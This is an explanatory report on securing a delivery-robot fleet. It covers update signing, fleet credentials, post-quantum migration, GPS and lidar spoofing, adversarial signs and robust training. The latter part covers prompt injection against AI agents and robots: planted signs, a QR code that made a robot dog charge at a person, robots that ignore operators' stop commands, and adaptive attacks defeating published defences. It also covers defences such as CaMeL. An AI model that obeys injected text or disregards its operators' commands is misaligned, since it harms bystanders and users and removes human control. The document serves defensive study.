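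The simplest way to protect an update is to sign it with one key and have every robot check the signature. But anyone who steals the key can reprogram the fleet, and the signature doesn't stop an attacker from offering an old update or blocking a new one. Researchers at New York University, the University of Michigan and the Southwest Research Institute designed Uptane for cars in 2016 on the assumption that attackers will sometimes steal keys. It divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys.

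| Role | What it signs | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that every role currently uses | Continued use of a stolen key |
| Targets | The fingerprint and size of each update, and the hardware it fits | An altered or substituted update |
| Snapshot | The version numbers of all the current Targets lists | A rollback to old lists, or a mixture of lists from different dates |
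| Timestamp | The fingerprint of the latest Snapshot, with an early expiry date | A withheld update |

Suppose version 7 of the robot's software has a serious flaw that version 8 repairs. An attacker who controls the robot's network connection offers version 7, with its genuine signature, to a robot that already has version 8. The robot remembers the version numbers in the last Snapshot it accepted and rejects any that are lower. Targets can also give each update a release counter, so that the robot refuses version 7 even if somebody lists it again by mistake.

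The attacker could instead keep version 8 from arriving by blocking new files and resending yesterday's. Yesterday's Timestamp soon expires, so the robot can detect that it has stopped receiving new files. It can't fetch the missing update, but it can alert the company, which has to decide in advance how long an out-of-date robot may keep working. Checking expiry dates also requires a trustworthy clock. If the robot took the time only from its satellite receiver, someone who spoofed the signal could make an expired file look current, so Uptane requires a secure source of time.

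How much a thief can do with a stolen key depends on the key's role. The company usually keeps the Timestamp and Snapshot keys on a connected server because it signs with them often. Someone who stole both could hide an update from the robots but couldn't sign a new program, because the Targets keys for the software stay offline. The holders of the Root keys can cancel stolen keys by signing a new key list that leaves them out. Different people hold the Root keys, also offline, and the robots accept a new list only if several of them sign it, for example three out of five.

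Uptane also separates the record of what software exists from the decision about who should install it. An image repository holds every approved program, signed with offline keys. A second server, the director, reads each vehicle's signed report of what it is running and chooses its next update. The director has to answer many vehicles a day, so its keys are online and easier to steal. A vehicle's main computer installs a program only if the fingerprints from the two sources agree. A thief with the director's keys could therefore delay updates or send the wrong approved program to a vehicle, but couldn't introduce a program of their own. Components with very little memory may check only the director's signature. The main computer passes files to these components, so a thief who controlled it as well as the director's keys could install their own program on them.

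The four roles can't detect malicious code that someone added to version 8 before the maker signed it. They also can't make a manufacturer write a fix. In the Robotic Hacking Community's database, 127 of the 255 flaws specific to robots (50%) had confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software, according to Modern Robotics. Carmakers have less choice, because UN Regulation 156 requires a managed update process for new vehicle types to be approved.

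### When one credential commands the fleet

Even if each of the delivery company's hundred robots has its own key, starts through secure boot and installs only properly signed updates, a thief could steal the credential that the dispatch program uses to log in to the fleet server. The thief could then ask the server to open every lid. The server would compute a valid, fresh code for each robot, and all hundred lids would open, even though every check on every robot had worked correctly.

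Separate keys did not isolate Shark's robot vacuums from one another. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate, so Amazon's cloud service could tell them apart, but the certificate's permissions extended to other vacuums in the same cloud region. On some models, tokay0 could also reach the camera, the map of the home and the Wi-Fi password. He watched one region for a day and counted more than 1.5 million serial numbers. Roughly 674,000 of those vacuums sent responses that he associated with the command feature. Modern Robotics stresses that the vacuums were visible on the network, which is different from having been hacked.

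Staff accounts can also give an attacker control of customers' cars. In January 2025 Curry and Shubham Shah described a Subaru employee website that reset passwords without checking that the person making the request owned the account. They could use one employee's account to find, unlock and start customers' cars in the United States, Canada and Japan. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of their report.

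Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will concentrate on credentials, cloud services and update channels. If that is right, a company with a fixed budget may gain more from restricting its server accounts than from adding another lock to the robot. The dispatch program could hold a credential that expires within the hour and opens a lid only at the address of a current order. A command to more than five robots at once could require a second person's approval. The company can store its keys in a hardware security module, a device that computes codes without releasing the keys. This helps only if the module also limits which requests it serves, because a thief who can request any code doesn't need the key. The same limits apply to credentials that the company gives to an AI agent.

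### Replacing cryptography in machines already in use

A car can stay on the road for fifteen years or more, and the mathematics behind its digital signatures may not stay secure that long. On 2 December 2026, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, called for a faster move to NIST's post-quantum algorithms. Three days later Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, gave part of the reason. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two laboratories had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The laboratories reported the weaknesses to the US government and are withholding their methods. According to their statement, the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect NIST's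 post-quantum standards.

The statement does not name the weakened algorithms. *Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, who had received a private briefing, singled out RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography when people asked which systems they should assume were at risk. RSA depends on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product, and elliptic-curve cryptography on the difficulty of reversing a calculation with points on a curve. Most machines that check signed software use one or the other. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but that was two days before the laboratories confirmed the weaknesses. How close the weaknesses come to allowing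 a usable attack remains secret.

Separate research has raised a smaller doubt about the replacements. On 30 November Anthropic released four papers on lattices, the mathematical structures behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum standards for key exchange and signatures. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) explains that one paper gives a new way for a quantum computer to attack the two standards, while the other three support the security of lattices. The attack would take more operations than there are atoms in the universe. *Do not ignore this* (ABC News, 2026) reports that independent cryptographers called the attack's scale "galactic", although Anthropic said its long-term confidence in this type of lattice had fallen.

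A robot maker therefore has good reason to stop using RSA and elliptic curves, and some reason to make ML-DSA easier to replace than those were. Crypto-agility is the ability to change algorithms without replacing the machine. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, treats it as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm.

The US National Security Agency has warned that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). This can happen with secure boot. If the program fixed in the robot's silicon can check only elliptic-curve signatures, no update can make it check another kind. Anyone who can work out the private key from the public one can then sign start-up software for every robot of that model. The agency also says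 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications. They could view any robot video they have recorded once the encryption fails, and no later update can prevent that.

The company also has to change the signature algorithm before anyone can forge the old signatures, because a robot uses the old algorithm to check the update that installs the new one. A robot that was switched off in a warehouse during the change will still accept the old signatures when it is turned on, so a technician should update it by cable before it goes online.

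Designers can make the change easier in new robots by including a second signature method in the fixed start-up program. This method should rest on different mathematics, as does NIST's SLH-DSA, which depends only on hash functions. If the robot requires both signatures, an attacker has to break both methods. Designers have to leave room for larger signatures, because an elliptic-curve signature commonly takes 64 bytes, the smallest ML-DSA signature 2,420, and the smallest SLH-DSA signature 7,856. Message formats need a field that identifies the algorithm, and the company has to disable the old algorithm after the change so that an attacker can't select it. The 24-bit codes on a car's internal network usually depend on a secret key shared by both ends, a kind of cryptography that Prince didn't list among the systems at risk.

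For delivery robots already in use, migration starts with an inventory of everywhere they use RSA or elliptic curves, including in suppliers' components. The NSA has told operators of sensitive government networks to find and remove unapproved encryption methods, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own migrations by several years, to the first half of 2027. A delivery company could update its servers on a similar schedule, but it would have to replace the main boards of any robots whose start-up program can't be changed, or plan to retire those robots.

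## Sensors fed false signals

Keys, signatures and secure boot protect the commands and programs that enter the delivery robot, but not the light that reaches its cameras or the radio signals that reach its satellite receiver. In sensor deception, an attacker manipulates these inputs and can make a robot with sound software act on false information about the street. The attacker doesn't need access to any computer to do this.

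A satellite receiver that accepts a spoofed signal keeps reporting a position, but the wrong one. Jamming instead drowns the signal in noise, so the receiver loses its position and can usually report the loss. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misread it, such as a stop sign with a few stickers that a human driver would ignore. The camera records the stickers accurately, but the model misinterprets them. Written instructions that a language model follows, like those on VicOne's flyer, are a different problem because the model reads the words correctly.

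### The drone and the yacht

Each positioning satellite broadcasts a message giving its orbit and the time, carried on a repeating code. The receiver times the code's arrival to work out its distance from each satellite, then computes its position from several of these distances. A timing error of 10 nanoseconds changes a measured distance by 3 metres. Civil GPS signals have no encryption or authentication, and public documents describe them in full, as Bhatti and Humphreys note in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*. The signals are also faint, so a stronger transmitter nearby can override them.

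In June 2012, a team from the University of Texas at Austin tried this on a drone at the invitation of the US Department of Homeland Security (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, *Drone Hack*, 2012). The drone was an unmodified model of a type that police forces used. It was hovering about 18 metres above the ground, 620 metres from the team's transmitter. The false signal indicated that the drone was rising, so its flight controller made it descend. A safety pilot stood by to take over.

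The drone was partly protected because it measured its height with an altimeter and ignored the height from GPS. However, its software still used the vertical speed from GPS to predict its next height, which was enough for false signals to bring it down. The team found it easy to make a drone crash but hard to steer one precisely, because that requires knowing the drone's true position to within metres and predicting how its autopilot will respond.

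A year later the team tested a 65-metre yacht, the *White Rose of Drachs*, off the coast of Italy. They moved its apparent position sideways at half a metre per second, about what an ocean current might do. The crew steered to correct the false drift, which took the ship off its route. Once it was 200 metres off, the team increased the drift to 2 metres per second, then stopped at 700 metres, leaving the yacht on a parallel track. According to UT Austin, no alarm went off and the electronic chart showed a straight line, although the people on board could feel the ship turn. The transmitter was on the yacht's own deck, so the test showed how a crew and its instruments respond to spoofing, but not how easily an attacker could spoof the signals from another vessel.

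### Spoofing across whole regions

Bhatti and Humphreys knew of no confirmed case of malicious spoofing when they wrote up the yacht test, but spoofing is now common near conflict zones. *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore* (Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues, 2026) studied the positions that more than 367,000 ships broadcast between late November 2024 and early February 2025. The researchers looked for ships that appeared to be on land, moving faster than 60 knots, or more than 5 kilometres from their predicted path. They then kept only the areas where many ships showed such errors at once, because a faulty transponder or a captain hiding a ship's location affects only one ship.

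They found 31 persistent hotspots, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. One was in the Red Sea, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground four months later, in May 2025, and was stuck for more than five weeks. The method uses a 5-kilometre threshold, so it detects only crude spoofing and would have missed the yacht test.

Aircraft have the same problem. Reports of spoofing rose 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming rose 67%, according to Aviación al Día's *2025 IATA Annual Safety Report* (2026), which summarises figures from the airlines' trade association. The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), listed 43 regions of airspace with signs of interference in the week to 25 November 2026, from Helsinki to Delhi. Such interference affects every receiver in range, so a delivery company in one of these regions could lose track of its robots even if nobody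 meant to attack it.

### Authenticating the satellites

Europe's Galileo system now lets receivers check that a navigation message is genuine. The service, Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), became operational in July 2025. Satellites can't hold a separate conversation with each receiver, so challenge-response is impossible, and OSNMA relies on delay instead:

1. The satellite broadcasts its message with a short code computed from the message and a secret key.
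2. The receiver stores both. It can't check the code yet because it doesn't have the key.
3. The satellite later broadcasts the key, which is by then too old to authenticate new messages.
4. The receiver confirms that the key belongs to Galileo's chain of keys, which it can trace back to a digital signature. It then computes the code for itself and compares the two.

This works only if the receiver can verify that the message arrived before the key became public. Otherwise, an attacker could wait for the key and use it to sign a false message. Receivers must therefore compare Galileo's time with a clock of their own. *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation* (2025) describes attacks that succeed by first corrupting that clock. The robot needs a source of time that the attacker can't tamper with, as it does for checking the expiry dates on software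 updates.

OSNMA also doesn't protect the signal's timing. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026) explains that an attacker can retransmit genuine messages with altered timing. Every message passes the check, but the receiver computes the wrong distances and therefore the wrong position. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) states that the service does not by itself guarantee an authentic position. It also restricts OSNMA to uses that can't endanger people, unless certified or otherwise legally approved systems complement it. A robot that crosses roads should therefore not rely on OSNMA alone.

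OSNMA still makes attacks harder, because an attacker can no longer succeed by inventing a false message. Newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry tachographs with OSNMA since December 2025, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). Galileo's operators plan to extend OSNMA to GPS messages and to introduce a Signal Authentication Service, which will authenticate the signal used to measure distance. Neither OSNMA nor the planned service can stop jamming.

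Receivers can also detect spoofing by checking the direction of the signals. Genuine signals arrive from satellites all over the sky, while a single transmitter sends all its false signals from one direction. A receiver with two antennas can detect the difference, and Bhatti and Humphreys considered this especially promising for ships, which have the room and budget for it. In 2014, researchers from Cornell University tried their own detector on the *White Rose*. It correctly identified attacks after the ship's receiver had been drawn to a false position, according to the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *A Red Team, A Blue Team, and the White Rose* (2014).

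### Checking the position against the wheels

A second GPS receiver is a poor check against spoofing because the false signal affects both receivers at once. Spare receivers became standard on ships after the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground near Nantucket in 1995. Its GPS antenna cable had come loose, and the navigation system began estimating the position from compass and speed alone. The crew didn't notice, and the ship drifted 31 kilometres off course. A spare receiver protects against a loose cable, but a check against spoofing needs a sensor that the false signal can't affect, such as the one in the delivery robot's wheels.

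The robot takes its last satellite position, adds the movement that its wheels have measured since, and so predicts the next position. The difference between the prediction and the new satellite position is the prediction error, *v*, which has an east part and a north part. Some error is normal. The covariance matrix *S* records how much each part usually varies and whether they vary together. The standard check, which Bhatti and Humphreys also used for ships, computes

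q = vᵀS⁻¹v

and raises an alarm when *q* exceeds a threshold. If ordinary errors follow a bell curve, *q* follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each axis. The chance that a genuine signal exceeds a threshold *t* is then e^(−t/2), so a 1% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of 9.21.

If the errors on the two axes are independent and each has a standard deviation of 3 metres, *q* is the squared distance between the predicted and reported positions, divided by 9. It reaches 9.21 at a distance of 3 × √9.21, or about 9.1 metres. Ordinary error can add to a false jump or partly cancel it, so the check catches a 9-metre jump slightly more than half the time and a 15-metre jump about 98% of the time.

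The 1% false-alarm rate applies to each check, so a robot that checks every second would raise a false alarm about every 100 seconds, too often for operators to tolerate. To reduce this to one a month, the company would have to raise the threshold to about 29.5, and a jump would then have to reach about 16 metres to trigger an alarm.

A slow drift passes the check because each prediction starts from the last satellite position, which was already false. If the false position moves 0.2 metres per second, each check measures only 0.2 metres of extra error, which on its own gives a *q* of 0.004. After a minute the position is wrong by 12 metres.

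A cumulative test adds up these small errors. The robot keeps a second estimate of its position, starting from a known point such as the depot and using only the wheels and a gyroscope. The gap between this estimate and the satellite position is the sum of all the errors since the start. Wheels slip, so the second estimate becomes less accurate with distance. The following figures assume a speed of 1.5 metres per second, a wheel error on each axis with a standard deviation of 2% of the distance travelled, and the original 1% threshold.

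| Time since the drift began | Extra error in each one-second check | Gap between satellite and wheel positions | Gap that triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.2 m | 2 m | 9.2 m |
| 30 seconds | 0.2 m | 6 m | 9.5 m |
| 50 seconds | 0.2 m | 10 m | 10.2 m |
| 60 seconds | 0.2 m | 12 m | 10.6 m |

The cumulative test detects the drift after about 51 seconds. By then the robot could be 10 metres from where it should be, so it needs its cameras to keep it on the pavement. The test could miss an even slower drift altogether, because the alarm threshold grows with the distance travelled. At this speed, the error from a drift below about 0.09 metres per second never reaches the threshold. Over a one-kilometre delivery, that could put the robot more than 50 metres off, at the wrong house. The robot can limit the error by resetting its wheel-based position whenever its cameras recognise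 a landmark on its map.

This test is harder to use on ships because a compass and speed log measure movement through the water, which is also moving. Bhatti and Humphreys ran their detector on the yacht's recorded data after the voyage, assuming a constant speed because the speed log was broken. They tested every 250 seconds because more frequent tests find only small errors, while longer gaps give the attacker time to finish. The detector missed the half-metre drift until the yacht was more than 200 metres off course. It caught the faster drift in time in four of five runs, which differed only in the timing of the first test. The researchers calculated that, even at the best interval, a worst-case attack would take a ship 200 metres off course undetected about nine times in ten.

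The company also has to decide what a robot does after an alarm. It might keep navigating for a while using its wheel sensors and cameras, or make a safe stop. If the robots always stop, an attacker who can't steer the fleet can still halt it by triggering alarms.

### Laser scanners and false echoes

Many autonomous vehicles measure distance with a laser scanner, or lidar, which sends out pulses of light and times the echoes. A false echo that arrives 20 nanoseconds early makes an object appear 3 metres closer. In *Cybersecurity Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, Hamad, Prehofer and colleagues warn that spoofing lidar, radar or cameras can create obstacles that don't exist or hide real ones. A vehicle may then brake suddenly for a false obstacle or hit a pedestrian it failed to detect. Their paper is a survey, so it doesn't establish how often such attacks would work against scanners now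 on sale.

Encrypting the scanner's data wouldn't help, because the false light arrives before there are any data to encrypt. Hamad and colleagues argue that many such flaws need checks on the physical signal, and give keyless car entry as an example. Thieves can relay messages between a car and a key several hundred metres away. The messages are genuine, so the car's cryptographic check passes and the doors open. Newer systems also time the radio signal's round trip. A relay can't make the signal travel faster than light, so the key's reply arrives too late. The receiver must also check the signal's shape, or an attacker may be able to make the reply seem to arrive early.

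A laser scanner can apply the same idea by varying its pulse timing unpredictably and rejecting echoes that don't fit. This makes false echoes harder to place, but it can't restore a real echo that a stronger light has drowned out. The vehicle needs another kind of sensor, such as radar, to cover that case, and a rule for when the two disagree.

### Altered signs and commercial cars

Researchers have known for years that stickers or printed patterns can make a model misread a traffic sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial car system in real driving conditions. The broadest test since then, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024, presented at a security conference in February 2025), had more mixed results. Wang, Xie and colleagues tried three published methods for hiding a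 sign from a model on four popular cars from 2023 and 2024. They couldn't inspect the cars' software, so they developed the patterns on two publicly available models and tested whether the patterns also worked on the cars.

Of the 30 combinations of car, sign, method and model, 28 failed every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, which tested whether the patterns carried over from one model to another. The other two combinations worked in all three attempts, both against the same car's stop-sign function, so the low average understates the risk to that car.

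Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason for the failures. Once the system on three of the four cars had detected a sign, it kept the result until the car passed that spot, even if the researchers had removed the sign a minute earlier. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that creates a false sign has to succeed only once. If a car has *n* independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works on each with probability *p*, it hides a real sign with probability pⁿ and creates a false one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With ten chances, an attack that works on each with 80% probability hides a sign in 11% of attempts, while one that works with 10% probability creates a false sign in 65%.

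Successive camera images are not independent, so these figures only illustrate the difference. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car the attacks fooled had such a memory for stop signs and the one car without it was never fooled. Differences between the cars' own models and the public ones probably matter too.

The researchers ran the tests at 5 miles per hour on a sunny car-park roof and didn't try false signs on the cars. Their results are good evidence that published sign-hiding attacks rarely work on an unfamiliar car. They are weaker evidence about attackers who buy the target model and refine a pattern against it, or who try to make a car detect a sign that isn't there.

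### The limits of robust training

Developers can make a model harder to fool through adversarial training. They first choose a set Δ of permitted changes, for example any change of up to 3% in the brightness of each pixel. For each training image *x* with correct label *y*, a program searches Δ for the change δ that causes the largest error *L*. The developers then adjust the model's weights θ to reduce that error:

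minimise over θ the average of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), for δ in Δ

Training therefore improves the model's answers only for the kinds of change in Δ. It does not guarantee correct answers even for those, because a better search might find a harmful change that the program missed.

Certified robustness is a proof that small enough changes to an input cannot alter the system's answer. In one method, randomised smoothing, the system adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the model's most common answer. If a large enough majority of the copies produce that answer, a theorem gives a distance within which no change to the image can alter it. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the pixels. For example, if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and at least 99% of noisy copies produce "stop", the certified distance is 1.16.

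In a greyscale image of a sign, 100 pixels by 100 with brightness from 0 to 1, a black sticker covering 200 white pixels, or 2% of the image, changes each of them by 1. Each change is more than thirty times the 3% limit used in training, and the distance between the original and altered images is √200, or about 14, far outside the range the certificate covers. A person would still see a stop sign with a small sticker on it. The certificate also guarantees only that the model's answer stays the same, even if the model misread the original sign.

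Developers can also train or certify a model against stickers, but only up to a size they specify, so the defense may not cover a larger sticker or a pattern of projected light. They can't make the model ignore every change to a sign, because some changes turn a 25 mph sign into a 35 mph one, and the model should detect those. Covering a wider range of changes tends to make the model less accurate on ordinary signs.

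Robust training does not help against a well-made counterfeit sign, because a model that classifies a fake stop sign as a stop sign has classified it correctly. To detect the fake, the car would have to compare the sign with something else, such as a map that shows no junction there. It would still have to obey a real temporary sign that road workers put up that morning.

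## Instructions hidden in the data an AI agent reads

The delivery robot's planner can fail in the same way as a car that obeys a counterfeit stop sign. Its language model may read a note accurately and still do harm by following an instruction from someone not authorized to give it. Security researchers call this attack prompt injection.

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by what the attacker can reach. In direct injection, the attacker controls part of the input that the agent's users normally supply and adds instructions to it. In indirect injection, the attacker has no access to the agent and plants instructions in a web page, document or other material that the agent later reads for its task. In the examples given by *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), a corrupted task queue would deliver a direct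 injection, and a printed notice on a kitchen counter would deliver an indirect one.

Jailbreaking is a different attack, in which the user is the attacker and persuades a model to break its developer's rules. The user of an injected agent is usually the victim. Defences against jailbreaks look for harmful requests, so they can miss an injected request such as "open the lid", which may be harmless in itself and wrong only because of who made it. The distinction is less clear for robots with microphones, because anyone within earshot can act as the user unless the robot checks who is speaking. In the 2025 CCC talk *Skynet Starter Kit*, researchers described jailbreaking the AI agent on a Unitree humanoid with a single spoken or typed sentence, then using the agent to take over the robot's computer.

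### Orders and material in one stream

A language model takes in a single sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each delivery, the robot's software joins the company's rules, the order, the customer's note and any writing the cameras pick up, and passes the result to the model. Special markers separate the parts, and developers train the model to give the company's rules more weight than the note. However, the model learns this priority from examples, and nothing in its design guarantees that it will apply the priority every time.

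Databases once had a similar flaw. Websites pasted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor who typed a fragment of a command could change what the database did. Developers solved the problem by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Today's language models have no separation that firm, because any token they read can affect everything they write afterwards.

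The company also can't tell the model to ignore every instruction in a note. A customer is entitled to write "Leave it by the side gate" but not "Open the lid at the corner", and the model can't reliably tell from the wording which instructions the customer may give.

### The confused deputy

Computer scientists call this kind of failure a confused deputy, after a 1988 paper by the programmer Norm Hardy. *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing records. Users could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one of them named the billing file. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

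A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do what they are not authorized to do themselves. Checking the identity of Hardy's compiler would not have helped, because it was the genuine compiler. The system failed to check on whose behalf the compiler was writing to the file.

An AI agent is easier to confuse than a compiler because it accepts requests in ordinary language from almost any source. Kim and colleagues list incidents in which agents following injected instructions gave attackers access to private code repositories, and others in which attackers used web-browsing agents to reach people's bank accounts. They find that agents generally become less secure as they become more flexible. An agent that reads arbitrary text, chooses its own steps and can change things in the world gives an attacker more opportunities than one that follows a fixed script.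 Memory adds to the danger because an instruction stored during one task can later affect a different one.

### Robots misled by text

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) studied how signs could take over the decisions of machines that use vision-language models, which work with both pictures and text. They used a program to search for wordings and designs that changed a model's decisions, then tested the resulting signs on agents for emergency drone landing, driving and aerial object tracking, and on a real robotic vehicle. The signs consistently worked better than earlier attacks. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) calls the work the first academic study of such attacks on AI systems with physical bodies.

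The signs work only if the model can read them, so better reading doesn't protect a robot and may make the attack more reliable. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, the researchers gave the model the hostile text directly rather than through a camera. They describe their success rates as an upper bound because a real camera would misread some of the words. Such errors become less common as cameras and models improve.

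In August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated the problem on a Unitree Go2 robot dog at the Black Hat security conference. According to *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), the team used only the robot's own camera and microphone, without stealing passwords or changing software. Two versions of Google's Gemini Robotics-ER model made the robot's decisions. In one test, phrases spoken nearby became part of the model's context and made the robot behave more aggressively. In another, the robot's behaviour changed markedly after it read a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up and jump.

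BT6 sorted the failures into three classes. In the first, a stranger's instruction makes the robot move against its task or its safety rules. In the second, the attacker's text or speech replaces the operator as the source of commands. In the third, the robot ignores, delays or reinterprets the operator's later commands because of what it read or heard earlier. The third class is the most worrying for anyone who relies on telling the robot to stop, because a stop command that passes through the same model may fail when the operator needs it. The delivery robot's stop button should therefore cut power to the motors without involving the planner.

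The team also found a function called "attack_people" and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance in the Go2's software. An injected instruction can only trigger functions that the machine makes available to the model. A maker can therefore eliminate some attacks by deleting functions that no legitimate task needs.

The VicOne demonstration in Taiwan, where a flyer made a robot dog raise its fists, had the same cause. VicOne's chief executive, Cheng Yi-li, told iThome that language models readily follow text that looks like a command, even if the robot's owner never gave it. He added that nobody can control everything a robot sees, which at home might include a newspaper advertisement. Many robot makers use open-source models, so an attacker can test an attack on a copy of the model before going near the robot. Antipov's report of BT6's talk gives no success rate for robots in ordinary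 use.

If robots were trained to stop whenever they read a warning, anyone could halt a fleet of them with a handwritten sign about a gas leak. But robots trained to ignore such signs might drive past a real leak.

### The case for a check outside the model

Many researchers conclude that a model should not be the last safeguard against injected instructions, and that ordinary software around it should decide which actions it may take. They argue that models receive instructions and data through the same channel, that no training method guarantees a model will resist an attacker who adapts to it, and that a single successful attack may be enough to cause the harm.

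The first premise describes current models well, but it need not hold for every model. *Only What You've Signed Up For* (Cardei, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) mentions designs that build the difference between trusted and untrusted text into the model itself. Even a perfect separation would not stop every attack. Kim and colleagues describe attacks that contain no instructions, such as a false value for a sensitive payment detail. An agent that pays invoices could treat every invoice purely as data and still send money to a criminal because the account number on the invoice was false.

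The best evidence for the second premise is *The Attacker Moves Second*, published by Nasr, Carlini and colleagues in October 2025. They tested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. In the original evaluations, most of these defences had attack success rates close to zero, usually against a fixed list of attacks. The researchers instead adapted their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers. They broke all twelve, most of them with success rates above 90%.

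Those attackers had time, many attempts and feedback on how close they had come. Someone sticking a label to a lamp post has less of all three, so the results overstate the risk from a casual attacker and are more relevant to an attacker who can practise on a copy of the model. The failure of twelve defences also doesn't prove that another would fail, but a company that relies on training alone needs a reason other than a low score against old attacks to believe its defence is different.

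On the third premise, Anthropic's November 2025 results for Claude Opus 4.5 show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. In a test with deliberately strong injections, a single attempt succeeded 4.7% of the time. The attacker succeeded in 33.6% of cases with ten attempts and in 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the last two figures would have been about 38% and 99%, so some cases evidently resisted every attempt. Anthropic has since released several newer models, which these figures do not describe.

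Even a much lower rate could be too high for a fleet. Suppose the delivery company's hundred robots make 3,000 trips a day past a hostile sign, and the model follows the sign once in a thousand readings. If the readings are independent, the chance that at least one robot complies that day is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The harm from one successful injection depends on the action it causes. A delivery robot that follows a false sign onto a longer route loses a few minutes, but if it is tricked into opening its lid, it can lose the groceries. The argument for an outer check is therefore strongest for actions that are harmful or hard to undo. Training models to resist injection is still useful, because a model that refuses most hostile instructions leaves fewer for the outer check to catch.

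### CaMeL, a plan that outside text cannot change

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) introduced CaMeL, a well-known example of an outer check. CaMeL uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out instructions exactly as written. Suppose a manager tells an email agent to send the latest sales report to the person named in Alice's last message.

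1. The first model sees only the manager's request. It writes a short program that finds Alice's last message, extracts an address from it, fetches the report and sends the report to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program one line at a time. The first model never sees what the messages contain.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, a second model reads the text and returns a value in a set form, in this case an email address. The second model has no tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
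4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. Anything computed from a labelled value keeps the label.
5. Before each action, a policy written in ordinary code examines the labels. It allows the action, blocks it or asks the user.

An attacker who gets an instruction into Alice's message can't add a step that deletes the inbox, because the plan was complete before any model read the message. The attacker might still make the second model return the wrong address. The interpreter records that this address came from an email, so the policy can block the agent from sending a confidential report there unless the address belongs to a colleague. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a policy lets an agent create a calendar event only if all the invitees are trusted.

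On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Its guarantees cover only what the policies forbid. If the manager asks for a summary of a web page, and the page causes the second model to write a false one, no policy on tools will detect it.

Fixed plans may reduce an agent's performance more in less predictable work than the benchmark suggests. Xiang and colleagues note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan or policy partway through, so the benchmark hardly tests the main weakness of a fixed plan. Outside the benchmark, ordinary events such as a missing file, a changed web service or, for a delivery robot, a closed pavement can make the original plan useless.

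### Letting the plan change safely

Xiang and colleagues describe an architecture for agents that have to adapt. One component proposes a plan and a policy, a second approves them, and a third turns the plan into specific actions. A policy enforcer then allows or blocks each action. The result of an action can lead to a new plan, which also needs approval. Xiang and colleagues compare several existing designs with this architecture and find a weakness in each.

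| Design | Effect of outside text on the plan | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None after the plan is made | Some tasks need a new plan |
| Progent | Another model reads the text in full and updates the policy | An attacker can target that model |
| PFI | The agent sees placeholders instead of untrusted text | Some tasks need the hidden information |
| AgentArmor | The agent replans freely, while a model traces where data goes and the system blocks forbidden flows | The tracing model reads the hostile text |
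| DRIFT | One model removes suspicious text and another decides whether to change the plan | An attacker may still mislead the models |

Cardei and colleagues apply the policy earlier, while the model is still writing the action. Their system, CoDA, uses diffusion language models, which start from a noisy sequence and revise all of it over many steps instead of writing from left to right. At each step, CoDA finds the parts of the draft that matter for security, such as the name of a tool or the recipient of a file. It then replaces the model's probabilities x̂ for those parts with the closest probabilities y that the policy permits:

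minimise D_KL(y ‖ x̂) over all permitted y

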